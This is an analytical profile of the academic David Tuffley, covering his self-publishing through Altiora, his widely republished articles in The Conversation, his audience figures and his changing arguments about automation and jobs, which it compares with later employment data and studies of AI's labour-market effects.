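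"Humans always in overall control" therefore works better as a requirement than as a prediction. If developers can't rely on a model to stay within its limits, they have to restrict what it can access, monitor what it does and be able to stop it.

Tuffley doesn't appear to have revised the 2019 argument in 2025 or 2026. The ethics chapter in the 2025 textbook drops the any-"no" rule in favour of weighing ethical theories. It names AI among the technologies that could do tremendous harm, but doesn't discuss AI systems that act on their own. It does teach the principle of least privilege, under which people get only the access they need for their jobs. Tuffley applies this to staff, but applying it to AI agents would be just as useful and would help put his call for human control into practice.

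## How did Tuffley become a frequent writer for the public?

David Tuffley first reached the public through Altiora Publications, the publishing business he founded in the early 1990s. He later became a media commentator, probably by 2005, since the audience figures in his biographical notes start from that year. By 2014 he was writing for The Conversation, a not-for-profit site where academics publish news and analysis for general readers. The notes don't include his reasons for starting to write for the public.

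He has often written and spoken about the future of work. He mainly argues that employers won't automate every job they could, so people should learn to work with machines instead of fearing them. This is a good reply to the most extreme forecasts of job losses, but it is less helpful to people looking for their first job.

### Altiora Publications and its books

Altiora's first titles were about managing software projects. According to Tuffley's author notes, the business is one of the oldest booksellers on the Web, older than Amazon. The notes give two founding dates, 1991 and 1994. The claim is plausible if the business was founded in 1994, because Amazon opened its website in 1995. If it was founded in 1991, it must have started out selling some other way, because the Web had only just become public and had almost no users.

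The later books cover a much wider range of subjects. A search for Tuffley's name on Kobo, an online bookshop, returns 51 results. The first 12 came out between 2010 and 2016 and include a version of the Tao Te Ching, self-help guides to anger and gratitude, a handbook on report writing, and glossaries of surfing and nautical terms. None is about the ethics of technology. Nine of the 12 cost US$4.95 and the rest cost less. According to the author notes, Altiora keeps its prices low so people on low incomes can afford the books.

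It is unclear how many books Tuffley has written. Notes about him give different totals, with over 60 titles on Healthed, more than 100 in Griffith University's 2025 edition of *Beyond Coding*, and over 130 on AbeBooks, which offers only 89. If the notes appeared in that order, he added about 70 titles in at most seven and a half years, or roughly nine a year. This is possible, since several Kobo blurbs describe short books. He may also have started counting print and electronic editions separately.

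Tuffley owns Altiora, so he doesn't have to persuade an outside publisher that a book is good or will sell. The totals therefore show little beyond how much he has written. The "millions of verified downloads" in two of the notes would be better evidence of demand, but it is unclear from the notes who verified them or how many were free.

Self-publishing also means that nobody else has to check the text. The Kobo blurb for the Tao Te Ching dates it to 2,500 years ago and calls it perhaps the oldest book still in print, but the *Iliad* and the *Epic of Gilgamesh* are older and also still in print. The blurb may not reflect the quality of the whole book, but an outside editor would probably have caught this error. *Beyond Coding* did get institutional backing when Griffith republished it, although Griffith was Tuffley's employer.

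### Why articles in The Conversation spread

The Conversation began in Melbourne in 2011. According to its profile on Policy Commons, a research database, it now has teams in Australia, the United States, Britain, France, Africa, Indonesia, Spain and Canada. Its professional editors work with university experts on each article, so Tuffley has had an outside check there that he doesn't have at Altiora. This check is weaker than peer review because an editor may not know the subject well enough to spot a technical mistake.

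The site lets other outlets republish its articles for free under a Creative Commons licence if they credit the source and leave the text unchanged, so a small news site can run a finished article by an academic.

*Job survival in the age of robots and intelligent machines* (2015), one of Tuffley's early articles for The Conversation, advises readers on the skills they will need as computers take over more work. The science site Phys.org and the charity news site Pro Bono Australia both carried it on 5 January 2015, and the economics blog MacroBusiness ran it under the headline *Job survival in the 21st century*. Tuffley had also written for The Conversation in 2014, with Amy Antonio, about women's internet access.

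In May 2023 at least five outlets republished Tuffley's *The FDA finally approved Elon Musk's Neuralink chip for human trials* (2023). Neuralink makes a coin-sized brain implant that communicates with a computer by Bluetooth, and the article discusses what had delayed human trials and whether the company had dealt with the concerns. Medical Xpress and India's ETV Bharat carried it on 30 May and Salon the next day, and ScienceAlert and Healthed also have copies.

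Tuffley's name appears in both Salon and ETV Bharat, probably because each picked up the same free article, not because two newsrooms sought him out. Republication shows that an editor thought the piece would interest readers, but it doesn't add to the number of articles he has written.

Tuffley's biographical notes also list the Washington Post and the Chicago Tribune among the newspapers that have republished him. Republication there would be a stronger sign of interest, because editors at large newspapers have far more material to choose from. The Post may have carried the January 2015 article, but the notes give no titles or dates.

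The Neuralink article is his latest Conversation piece with a firm date, though there may well be newer ones. The 2025 textbook still describes him as a regular contributor to mainstream media.

### Readers, listeners and festival audiences

The most recent figure for Tuffley's readership, over 3 million, probably counts page views. The Conversation gives republishers a hidden image that records each view on their sites. The image's label seems to have leaked into the text of one trade site's copy of a 2018 article, where a paragraph begins "The ConversationWhen I go to the doctor". If the total comes from this counter, it includes a reader again for each article they opened, even if they read only the headline.

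Two of the notes also give his global "audience reach" since 2005 as more than 100 million. Reach usually means the combined audience of the outlets, whether or not people paid attention to the item. An interview on a radio programme with 200,000 listeners adds 200,000, and a second interview adds another 200,000 even if the same people are listening. Five hundred such interviews would total 100 million. The figure is therefore believable for a busy commentator, but it is a poor guide to how many different people have heard him.

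Griffith University calls Tuffley one of its most prolific contributors to print, radio and television. The university is well placed to compare its staff but also has a reason to promote them.

Some of his talks grew out of his articles. The notice for his June 2015 library lecture on the future of employment repeats almost word for word a line from the January article about the half a million Australian jobs that machines might take over. In October 2016 he joined the AI researcher Toby Walsh and three others on the Integrity 20 panel "Moral Machines", which covered algorithms, driverless cars and drones. He was a panellist at the 2017 World Science Festival in Brisbane and returned as a speaker in 2019.

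The 2017 event was almost certainly "Frankenstein Anxiety", a panel on robots that replace people. Griffith University's announcement opens with warnings from Bill Gates and Elon Musk that AI could destroy humanity. Tuffley replies that there is no need to worry, because robots are moving into jobs that are dirty, remote or badly paid. His reply is a reasonable answer to fears of unemployment, but it doesn't address the danger Gates and Musk described. He made a fuller case on AI risk in his 2019 law journal article.

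### The argument about jobs

In the January 2015 article, Tuffley wrote that a computer could do almost any job that people can describe as a process. He thought people would always do some jobs, for economic, social or nostalgic reasons or because robots would be impractical. He advised readers to become curious, ethical and able to combine ideas from several disciplines.

Tuffley sounded more alarmed later that year. In *Australia must prepare for massive job losses due to automation*, he discussed a report by the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy research group. The report estimated that computers threatened nearly 40% of Australian jobs, and more than 60% in some rural areas. Tuffley wrote that up to five million jobs were likely to disappear by 2030, ten times the figure he had quoted in January. He supported the report's recommendation that Australia copy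 Denmark, where employers can hire and fire easily but workers get decent unemployment benefits and very good retraining.

By 2017 he was telling reporters that people had exaggerated the threat of automation to jobs. In the NZ Herald's *Are robots really going to take our jobs?* he accepted that machines would take some jobs, but said that "just because a job can be automated does not mean it will be". This is a good objection to his own use of the CEDA figures, which estimated how vulnerable jobs were to computerisation. If a machine costs too much or customers dislike it, an employer may keep the worker it could replace.

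Tuffley makes the argument at greatest length in *We should learn to work with robots* (February 2018). The article starts from a review of 19 reports on automation, whose forecasts ranged from a few million lost jobs to hundreds of millions. He concludes that nobody knows how many jobs will be lost, but he seems to favour a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI would remove 1.8 million jobs by 2020 and create 2.3 million, a net gain of 500,000. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, featured him on the same theme in *Join the robots* on 19 February 2018.

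His attitude to forecasts had clearly changed since 2015, but the 2018 article gives the same reasons why people will still do some work, in nearly the same words.

Those reasons protect some workers much better than others. Tuffley says he wants a human across from him when he visits the doctor, and many patients would agree, but few people care who processes the doctor's invoices. The economic reason is also temporary, because a machine too expensive this year may be cheap in five years.

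He also gives a historical example. When personal computers made typing pools redundant in the 1980s, newspapers and radio lamented the losses, but the new IT industry eventually created more jobs than had been lost. Tuffley adds that typists' skills were in greater demand than ever because everyone used keyboards. But once everyone can type, employers have little reason to pay someone just to type, and his 2015 article lists word processor typists among the shrinking occupations. He makes a similar point about weaving, which skilled craftspeople still do today. But handloom weavers' wages collapsed in the early nineteenth century, and people who lose their jobs may never recover even if total employment does.

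Tuffley's best-known example of people and machines working together is from chess. He cites former world champion Garry Kasparov's observation that the strongest player was a human working with a computer, ahead of a computer alone. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little, if anything, so such a partnership can be a stage on the way to full automation. Tuffley also assumes in the article that AI suits only very specific tasks and that more general AI is "many decades away". That part is now badly out of date, because a single AI model can write software, summarise a contract and explain a medical scan.

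Tuffley argued in his research that people can describe leadership as a process. If a computer could do almost any job that people can describe that way, it could presumably lead a team, yet in 2018 he listed leadership among the skills that workers would still need. He could reply that his leadership model sets out goals and outcomes, and that a computer would need much more than these to do the work. But people can list goals and outcomes for nearly any job, so being able to describe a job as a process would then be a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

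### What has happened to jobs since

In a January 2015 article, Tuffley repeated a claim, which he attributed to the US Department of Labor, that nobody had yet thought of around 65% of the jobs people would be doing in ten years. This was wrong, because in 2025 most people still worked in familiar occupations such as nursing, teaching, driving and retail. The jobs that the article listed as likely to be in demand, from accountants to bricklayers, all existed already, which was a reason to doubt the claim.

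The prediction about five million Australian jobs is for 2030. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, employment grew from just under 12 million people in 2015 to more than 14.5 million in 2025, and unemployment fell from about 6% to a little over 4%. Machines may have replaced many workers in that time, but new jobs outnumbered those lost, as Tuffley expected in 2018.

Most of that decade came before AI could do much office work, so studies of the years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are a harder test. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used AI chatbots, but the researchers found no significant effect on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. This fits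 Tuffley's view that jobs can survive when a machine can do parts of them.

But an average can hide losses among a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare workers by age and by their occupations' exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Young software developers did especially badly, although application and web developers were on Tuffley's 2015 list of jobs likely to be in demand.

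The American study doesn't prove that AI caused the whole fall. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected each firm as a whole, which accounts for some of this but probably not all. But the Danish data run only to 2024 and the American data to mid-2025, and AI has become much more capable since then, so the effects may now be larger.

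The American results partly support Tuffley's advice to work with machines. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and were absent where they mainly use it to help them work. But new graduates can't choose how an employer uses AI, and the employer may use it to avoid hiring them at all. The Danish policies that Tuffley recommended in 2015 would also help new graduates less than experienced workers, because unemployment benefits and retraining mostly serve people who have already had a job.
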